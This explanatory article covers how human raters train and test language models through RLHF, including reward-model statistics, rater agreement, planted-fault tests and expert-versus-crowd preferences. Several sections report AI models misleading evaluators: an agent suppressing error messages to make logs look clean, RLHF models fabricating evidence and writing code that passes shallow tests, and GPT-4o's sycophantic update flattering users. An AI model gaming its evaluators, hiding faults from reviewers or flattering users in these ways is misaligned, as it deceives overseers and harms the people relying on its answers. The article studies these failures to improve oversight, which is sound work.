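# When Non-Expert Raters Miss What AI Oversight Needs to Catch

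## How human ratings train and test language models

In its first stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting program continues documents but is not yet an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows an untuned model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gave the right name, then continued with governors, senators and fragments of web pages.

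Developers turn such a program into an assistant partly by paying people, called raters (annotators or labelers in much of the literature), to judge its answers. Raters pick the best of several answers, and further training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they picked. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers also use raters to test the finished model, so a kind of fault that raters overlook can survive training and then go unreported in the test.

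### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

Suppose a user asks a language model how long a tenant has to appeal against an eviction order, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is confident and well organised but gives the wrong deadline, while answer B is plainer but correct. A rater reads both and picks A, a choice called a preference judgment.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. Raters rank outputs; designers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output; they train a reward model on the rankings; and they use its scores to guide the language model's training. A reward model is a language model with a different last layer, so it produces a single number for a prompt and an answer instead of more text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022)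 introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Raters for that paper ranked four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs of answers, and the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

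Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the gap is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the model predicts that a rater will choose A 69% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. Training penalises the reward model by −log P, where P is the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. Adjusting the scores to reduce the penalty widens the gap in the first case and narrows it in the second. Over many similar pairs, the gap settles where the predicted share of choices matches the observed share. If nine raters in ten choose the confident answer with the wrong deadline, the gap tends toward log 9, or about 2.2, in favour of the wrong answer.

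The true deadline affects this calculation only if it changes what raters choose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats this as a matter of statistical design, in which who or what supplies the labels determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this step, with no human labels. Whatever the reward model learned from the rated pairs therefore affects answers that no rater has read. Optimizing hard for an imperfect score can also lead to over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while quality on independent measures peaks and then falls. Ouyang and colleagues limited this with a penalty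 for drifting too far from the starting model, but the penalty applies whether the deadline in an answer is right or wrong.

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) collects studies in which reward models favoured confident-sounding answers, long answers, and style over content. A reader can judge how confident an answer sounds, how long it is, and how it is written without knowing the subject. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the rated pairs of answers, so they depend on the same judgments.

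### Ratings as a test

Raters make much the same judgments in evaluation, but there the purpose is to find out which of two models is better or how often a model makes mistakes. In the InstructGPT tests, raters compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

Most of those raters had also supplied the training data, so Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group that had not. The second group preferred the new models at about the same rate. In a related experiment, reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for raters inside it. These results are good evidence that the models had not just learned a few raters' quirks, but much weaker evidence about faults that neither group could see, since both groups came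 from the same vendors.

The raters' instructions also changed, from prioritising helpfulness during training to prioritising truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Telling raters to prioritise truthfulness helps only when they can recognise an untruth. Any careful reader can do that in some tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, by comparing the summary with the source. On tasks of this kind, raters found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. They can't check answers to the eviction question this way because it comes with no source.

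### Who the raters are

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It used a screening test to measure their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and their skill at spotting harmful content. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values for their models, summarises the published demographics: 53% of the raters were in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and about 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. The survey found no further information for GPT-4 and its successors.

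*WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, had a similar setup. It used 56 contractors, most with at least an undergraduate degree, who spent about ten minutes on each comparison. Five of them produced around half the data.

The typical rater is careful and educated, but not an expert in the subject. A "fluent but non-expert" rater can read an answer, follow its argument and write a plausible verdict on it, but cannot check its substance. A biology graduate is in that position with a question on tenancy law. Developers hire crowd raters for general literacy, without testing their subject knowledge, while expert raters have shown that knowledge through credentials, a test or both. The standard for "expert" varies. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd raters and two experts, the experts had a graduate degree in the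 relevant domain, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper that trains reward models on the data.

### Where no automatic check exists

In some fields, developers can replace the rater with an automatic check. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and a short script extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Developers can also check code by running it against known inputs and outputs, and formal proofs by using a proof checker. Training on such checks, which Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has become a large part of how developers build reasoning models. It removes the rater's blind spots from the reward, but tests still cover only the cases that someone wrote down.

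No such script exists for an explanation of opportunity cost, medical advice or an account of a border dispute, so someone has to judge whether the answer is accurate, complete and fair. Developers increasingly use language models as automated graders for part of this work, but they commonly validate those graders against human labels, so the grading still depends indirectly on human judgment.

### Random error and blind spots

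*Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how the choice of raters changes preference labels, describes the field's usual assumption that raters are noisy instruments measuring a single underlying quantity. If that is right, collecting more ratings corrects individual errors. When one rater misses a wrong deadline, others catch it, and the majority label is correct.

The mathematics behind this dates to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Coyne accepts this reasoning as a defence of majority labels on matters of fact. But if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

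Take a fault that each rater catches with probability 0.4, independently of the others. A majority of five catches it when three, four or all five do:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 ≈ 0.32

The same sum for other cases gives:

| Number of raters | Majority catches the fault, if each rater does so with probability 0.4 | The same, with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
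| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |

The misses in the right-hand column are random errors, which average out with more raters. In the left-hand column, most raters miss the fault in the same direction, so adding raters makes the wrong verdict more certain.

The raters' errors carry over to the reward model. Suppose raters who miss the fault prefer the faulty answer. With one rater per pair, 60% of the labels favour that answer, and the gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores tends toward log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4. If the developer instead labels each pair by the majority verdict of 25 raters, 85% of the labels favour the faulty answer and the gap grows to about 1.7. Lambert puts the price of a human preference judgment in 2026 at a dollar or more, and each majority label costs 25 times as much as a single rater's label.

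A good average can hide this. Imagine that raters catch half of all faults with probability 0.9 and the other half, which need specialist knowledge, with probability 0.3. The average is a respectable 0.6. A majority of 25 will catch nearly all of the first kind and about 2% of the second, or 51% overall, which is worse than a single rater. The raters' errors are no longer independent across the whole set, because they cluster on the same items. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a paper on combining the answers of several AI models, gives the variance of the average vote as

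p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

where N is the number of voters, p the chance that each is right, and ρ the average correlation between them. As N grows this shrinks toward p(1 − p)ρ and no further. In the mixed example ρ is 0.375, which makes 25 raters worth 2.5 independent ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured this with 15 language models as the voters, using multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. These percentages are weak evidence of how human raters would do, but attractive wrong options can mislead people too.

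Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, so careful filtering makes it a very reliable signal. That seems fair for faults that raters can see. But when most raters miss the same kind of fault, their error is a bias, and filtering out the minority vote removes the few correct judgments.

### What agreement statistics measure

Developers often check raters by how often they give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Raw percentages flatter, because two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Chance-corrected measures subtract this. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

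κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share to expect if each rater kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. With p_e at 50%, the InstructGPT figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more raters. Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − D_o/D_e, compares observed with expected disagreement, and also handles missing ratings and ordered scales.

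None of these formulas contains a term for the truth. In the following invented example, two raters pass or fail 100 answers. Some answers are sound, some have a fault any reader would notice, and some have a fault only a specialist would notice.

| Kind of answer | Number | Both pass it | Both fail it | Raters split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40 | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Visible fault | 30 | 0 | 28 | 2 |
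| Specialist fault | 30 | 28 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 28 | 6 |

The raters agree on 94 of the 100 answers. If each passes 69, the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.69² + 0.31², or 0.57, and kappa is 0.86, which most projects would welcome. But both raters are wrong on 28 of the 30 answers with a specialist fault, and in the data those 28 look the same as sound answers.

To tell the two rows apart, a developer needs gold labels, which are answers treated as correct when checking raters. The *WebGPT* team did a version of this by completing around 100 comparisons themselves and giving the same ones to every rater. Raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. Such a check can identify raters who disagree with the researchers, but it would reveal the wrong eviction deadline only if the researchers knew the right one.

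## Testing whether raters can detect a fault

Raters can agree with one another and still all miss the same fault, so a developer has to test for each suspected fault directly. The simplest way is to plant the fault in some answers and mix them with answers that don't have it. Raters judge the answers without knowing which are which, and the developer counts how often they object to each kind. Experts judge the same answers under the same conditions. If the experts catch the fault and the crowd raters don't, the crowd raters probably lack knowledge rather than time or clear instructions.

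### The planted-fault test

1. Name one fault, narrowly enough that two specialists would agree on whether an answer has it. "Inaccurate" is too broad, but "gives the wrong deadline for appealing against an eviction order" will do. Include small and large versions of the fault. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an automated grader for teaching videos, planted errors in the grader's scores and asked experts to check them. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the planted score was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. A test made only of gross errors would flatter the raters.

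2. Build matched answers. Start from a sound answer and change only the words that carry the fault, for instance from 14 days to 30. Both versions then have the same length, fluency and confidence, so style can't explain a difference in the verdicts. If raters judge answers one at a time, no rater should see both versions, because the contrast would point straight to the deadline.

3. Have independent experts fix the gold labels. They should not have written the answers or belong to the expert pool under test, and they need sources and as much time as they want. Drop any answer on which they can't agree.

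4. Give both pools the time limit, instructions, tools and pay of the real job. A rater who could find the deadline in twenty minutes of searching may not find it in three. Record the verdict that would enter the training data, since raters can notice a fault and still not act on it. The experts in *EduPanel* agreed less with planted errors than with correct scores, but they rarely revised their own ratings.

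5. Compare hits and false alarms. A hit is an objection to a faulty answer, and a false alarm is an objection to a sound one.

Hits mean little alone, because a rater who objects to everything scores 100%. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to tell faulty from sound answers from the readiness to object. It assumes that each answer raises some amount of suspicion and that the rater objects once the suspicion passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives two measures:

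d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

H is the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is 0.84. The sensitivity d' is the distance between the average suspicion that faulty and sound answers raise, in units of their spread. The criterion c locates the threshold, and a positive value means that the rater is slow to object. Three invented pools show how the measures behave:

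| Pool | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Experts | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Suspicious crowd raters | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.17 | −0.76 |

For the first pool, z(0.45) is −0.13 and z(0.35) is −0.39, so the difference is 0.26. The suspicious raters match the experts' hit rate but can hardly tell the two kinds of answer apart.

A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make z infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. With this correction, 40 hits in 40 trials give a rate of 40.5/41, or 0.988.

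Many raters compare two answers instead of judging one. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) analyzed a task of this kind, telling AI answers from human ones, by treating the target in first position as the signal. For faults, a hit means calling the first answer faulty when it is, and a false alarm means calling it faulty when the fault is in the second. The criterion then measures how much a rater favors one position. The two answers should differ in wording as ordinary answers do, or the altered deadline will stand out. Under the theory's standard assumptions, an unbiased rater with a single-answer d' of 0.26 picks the faulty answer from a pair about 57% of the time, compared with 88% for a d' of 1.68.

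#### When to stop using a pool

The theory has no pass mark, so the developer should set one before seeing the results. A defensible rule is to stop using crowd raters for a fault if experts clearly detect it under the same limits and the crowd's d' can't be distinguished from zero. A hit rate below one half is a second reason to stop, because majority voting then lowers it further. If d' is reasonably high but the hit rate is low, the raters can see the fault but hesitate to report it, and clearer instructions and a retest are worth trying before dropping them.

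The invented crowd raters fail on both counts. With 100 faulty and 100 sound answers, the 95% interval for d', using the usual large-sample approximation, is −0.09 to 0.61 for the crowd and 1.29 to 2.08 for the experts. These intervals assume independent judgments, so they should be wider when a few raters supply most of the verdicts. Crowd raters who fail on legal deadlines may still judge well whether a summary matches its source. If experts also score near zero on a task, replacing the crowd with them won't help, because the task needs more time, a source to check against or some other method.

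A developer who skips the test is unlikely to notice the problem later in the reward model's accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on it. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for a small model, and 33% for a larger one. With half the labels reversed, using the reward model to select the best of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, although the selected answers' scores kept rising as the number of answers grew. Reversals did far more damage on close pairs, which is also where a matched fault would cause them.

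Raters' written reasons are not a safe substitute either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 crowd raters chose between two answers and then explained their choice. On some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and one rater praised a swapped-in answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. The experiment didn't test whether raters can find a fault, but it shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that they checked the answer.

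### How a confident tone hides errors

Matching the answers for tone matters because tone affects which errors raters report. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowd raters marked the errors, and the researchers labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Compared with the researchers, the crowd raters reported too few factual errors and departures from the information in the request. This shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality.

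This was only approximately a planted-fault test, because the researchers' own labels were not independent and the instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong. The share of refusals also rose from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of the comparison. However, crowd raters reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, which is hard to explain by the change in content.

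Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern well. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers written for a different prompt, and raters marked these down more than 97% of the time. A rater can pass this kind of attention check and still miss every wrong deadline. Bonuses may not help much either. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people correcting AI-suggested labels showed a weak tendency to report too few errors, and paying the top performers extra made no meaningful difference.

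The models of 2023 are out of date, but lay readers still have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) collected ratings of chatbot answers on gardening, mathematics and medicine. Correct answers averaged 3.77 for perceived accuracy and incorrect ones 3.62, a gap of roughly 0.17 standard deviations. Trust in the incorrect answers dropped sharply once participants learned that they were wrong, so the participants cared about accuracy but couldn't detect it themselves.

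Hedging can also help people reject an AI's wrong messages, but only if it tracks the model's errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to an AI partner's messages where the partner was wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for the correct ones. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 were in correct messages, and the effect on acceptance was not significant.

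The source of an argument may matter too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human and AI persuaders. Human persuaders did worst when they argued for false claims they disbelieved, and the advantage of arguing for the truth was clearest among humans. A person defending something they don't believe may show signs of disbelief that a model's text lacks.

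### What training does with faults that raters can't see

Faults can become harder for raters to detect during training than they are in a fixed set of answers, because the language model changes in response to the raters' verdicts. The faults that remain may be the ones raters miss. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when raters see only part of what a system did.

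In their model, a sequence of events s has a true value G(s), but the rater sees only an observation o(s). The rater forms a belief B about which events could have produced that observation, and judges by the average value under the belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′), summed over the possible sequences s′

Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they reflected G. With unlimited comparisons, it instead learns G_obs up to a constant, and so trains the system to produce whatever looks best to the rater.

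Lang and colleagues model missing information rather than knowledge, but a rater who cannot check a legal deadline is in a similar position. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the rater believes that confident answers are right 90% of the time and cautious ones 60%. The rater then values a confident wrong answer at 0.9 and a cautious correct one at 0.6, so training favours the wrong answer. The rater has overestimated the wrong answer by 0.9 and underestimated the correct one by 0.4.

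Averaged over everything a system does, these errors obey a simple identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

When the system that looks best differs from the one that is truly best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best system. The gap between apparent and true value is therefore larger, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the system sacrifices real value to make its good work visible. Neither definition requires an intent to deceive. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, and it gives the direction of the error but not its size.

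In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software while the rater reads only a log. The agent can run a command that suppresses error messages. If the rater isn't suspicious enough of a log with no errors, training teaches the agent to use that command. In the other example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default. If the rater is too suspicious when the log shows nothing, training teaches the agent to produce long logs that the rater would rather not read. By the same reasoning, we should expect answers with hidden weak points and answers padded with displays of effort.

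In principle, a developer could correct for this by modelling what raters believe. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary training had missed the best behaviour. The correction found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The method requires knowing the raters' beliefs, and even then some ambiguity can remain. For example, when the software installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent used the error-hiding command, so no number of comparisons can show which the rater would prefer.

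When answers are simply right or wrong, the identity implies that if training raises approval without raising accuracy, raters must approve more wrong answers, reject fewer right ones, or both. An experiment can test this prediction.

### An experiment on misleading answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured these quantities with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. For a reading task, they hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each evaluator had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and could see the source passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, too many to read properly in that time. For a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could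 run their own tests. The gold labels came from people working without time limits.

The researchers compared outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. They trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model built from earlier judgments of the same task and once with one built from general chatbot preferences. In programming, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, an imitation of how the students checked code. Accuracy barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but the evaluators' verdicts did:

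| Set-up | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

A false approval is a miss, so the hit rate in the first reading set-up fell from 59% to 35%. After training, these evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. Evaluators had not started putting in less effort. Those in the reading set-up used their full three minutes both before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

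The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the three to five tests an evaluator typically wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for actual correctness, false approvals rose much less. This fits the theory that the problem comes from rewarding the appearance of correctness.

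### The re-examination

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code and concludes that major bugs may explain much of the effect. The findings first appeared in a LessWrong post in December 2025. During training on the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that, by a language model's estimate, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no passage at all. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so there was little left to reward except a plausible argument.

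Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward. When they used the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They next gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

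A third run went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the older model or the prompts as well as the missing text, and the researchers did not separate these causes.

They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming set-up, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun the training. They agree that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, both in theory and in real products trained on users' ratings. But they doubt that this experiment shows how much ordinary training on hired raters' judgments leads models to mislead, and they think the reported effects are probably much too large.

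According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the flaws were part of the design. It said that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated raters who have no time to check a long source. It added that popular training software often truncates texts, but granted that leading laboratories may have the resources to process longer ones. The team stood by its claim because it had neither prompted the models to deceive nor explicitly rewarded them for deceiving.

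The reply is reasonable about hurried raters, but it narrows the claim. The experiment shows what can happen when the reward can't depend on the truth, which is a more extreme condition than raters sometimes missing it. The dispute doesn't undermine the measurements of the evaluators, because they had the full passage. Given three minutes and more persuasive wrong answers, they approved up to 70% of those answers. A developer choosing raters should worry about that figure, whatever made the answers persuasive.

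### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a real product involves ratings by users rather than hired raters. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

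OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

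Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of its launch evaluations measured it.

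The company chose to go with the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April.

The testers were at a disadvantage in that decision because they had only an impression to weigh against favourable numbers. A planted-fault test could have given them numbers too, by comparing how often users and testers each preferred a sycophantic answer to an equally fluent one that disagreed with the user. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and block a launch over qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good.

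## How expert and crowd preferences differ

A planted-fault test checks one fault at a time, but most preference data comes from a looser task, in which raters say which of two ordinary answers they like better. Measuring how much the choice of raters changes those labels requires experts and crowd raters to judge the same pairs. MultiPref, the public dataset described earlier, compares answers from six language models, and two crowd raters and two experts judged every pair. *Whose Gold?* reanalysed their individual verdicts in August 2026.

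### How often the two pools disagree

The two experts on an item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so any "expert majority" depends heavily on the rule for resolving such disagreements. Depending on the rule, experts and crowd raters named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items. The main analysis avoids this problem by keeping only the 2,885 items (28%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd raters did too. On these items, experts and crowd raters gave different labels 23.6% of the time, counting a tie as a label, and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

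The figures are similar in MT-Bench, a second dataset, where two pools of raters gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. But one pool was the benchmark's creators and the other was experts they recruited, so two groups of knowledgeable people can differ about as much as experts and a crowd.

Some reversals would occur even if expertise made no difference. Suppose all four raters are interchangeable, and each picks the more popular answer with probability 0.8. Among the items where both pairs of raters are unanimous, the pairs will name opposite winners with probability

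2 × 0.8² × 0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²)² ≈ 0.11

That is slightly more than the 9.2% in MultiPref. *Whose Gold?* does not compare its figure with a baseline of this kind, although the data would allow it. When four raters split two against two, both experts would be on the same side in a third of cases by chance, so only a higher rate would suggest an effect of expertise. Until someone checks this, 9.2% is best read as the share of clear verdicts that flip when a developer replaces one pair of raters with another, with an unknown part of that share due to expertise.

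### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

Ranking the six models by how often they won gave the same order with expert labels as with crowd labels. The six models in MT-Bench also kept their order. A ranking can stay the same when many individual preferences are reversed, because the reversals cancel out, but this does not protect a reward model trained on the same labels.

Crowd errors can cancel out in model win rates and still affect a reward model trained on the same labels. For example, two models, X and Y, might give confident wrong answers equally often, and a crowd might prefer those answers to cautious correct ones. If each model wins 46 of 1,000 comparisons this way, experts would reverse all 92 results, but neither win rate would change because each model would lose 46 wins and gain 46. A reward model learns which features of an answer win, without information about which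 model wrote it. The crowd's labels would give it 92 examples of a confident wrong answer beating a cautious correct one and none of the opposite.

*Whose Gold?* offers this inheritance as a conjecture and does not train a reward model to test it. Related evidence suggests that reward models score disputed pairs of answers much as they score pairs that raters agree on. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, a similar dataset in which raters score answers from 1 to 5. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, scored two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on which was better. When some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was still 1.34 points.

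The unchanged ranking was also partly luck. Switching from expert to crowd labels moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If the shifts follow a normal curve, the chance that two neighbouring models swap places is

P(swap) = Φ(−gap / 2.6)

where Φ gives the share of the curve below a point. The closest two models were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping.

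At least one swap is more likely in a longer ranking, because there are more neighbouring pairs and the gaps between them are smaller. Ten models spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart. Each neighbouring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping, and the chance of at least one swap among the nine pairs would be 86%. With twenty models, that chance would be 99.97%.

These percentages are rough, though the risk clearly grows with the number of models. For six evenly spaced models, the formula gives 28%, which matches the result of resampling the real data. *Whose Gold?* treats this match as support for the estimates for longer rankings. But the real models were not evenly spaced, and putting their actual gaps into the formula gives about 60%.

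Researchers in machine translation met these problems earlier. Gehrmann explains that they test whether an evaluation method correctly ranks both systems and individual outputs, because a method that does one well may not do the other well. Gehrmann also cites 2021 work by Freitag and colleagues, which compared professional and crowd scoring of translations, as evidence that using better-qualified raters can lead to drastically different conclusions.

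### Whether automated graders follow the crowd

*Whose Gold?* also tested three automated graders, all open-weight models (two from the Qwen family and one from Google), on a sample of 2,500 MultiPref items. Each grader judged every pair in both orders, and the main comparison used only items where the order did not change its verdict. All three agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. With all items included, the differences shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three were no longer clearly different from zero.

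The cause of this lean is unknown. The graders' own training may have relied on crowd preferences, but *Whose Gold?* could not check this without access to the training data. The lean is also smaller than the effect of answer order. The same graders reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of items when the answers swapped places.

Automated graders sometimes agree with experts more than the crowd does. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, a crowd and several language models score 200 supportive conversations on 21 questions. Median agreement with the experts (weighted kappa) was 0.60 for the main language model and 0.33 for the crowd. The models in that study worked from specific questions with scored examples, which may explain why they came closer to the experts, though the task was different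 too. A developer's claim that its grader agrees with human raters means little unless it specifies which raters.

### Comparisons in other fields

The largest recent comparison used fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading US creative writing programmes and three AI models to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The expert readers were 28 people trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, and the lay readers were 516 college-educated people from the crowd-work site Prolific. Both groups compared pairs of excerpts without knowing which one came from an AI. Some AI excerpts came from models prompted with examples of the author's work, and others came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on the author's complete books.

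| How often readers chose the AI excerpt | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Further-trained AI, closeness to style | 74% | 80% |
| Further-trained AI, writing quality | 58% | 70% |

The first two rows are converted from the published odds ratios, using the scale that reproduces the published percentages in the other two rows. For prompted AI, a developer would have concluded that the AI wrote better than the trained writers if the raters were general readers, but worse if they were experts. For the further-trained model, both groups preferred the same side, by different margins.

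The expert readers had also written the human excerpts. They never judged their own, but they might have favoured work that resembled it. Loyalty to human writers can't fully explain their preferences, though, because the same readers preferred the AI's writing once its style improved.

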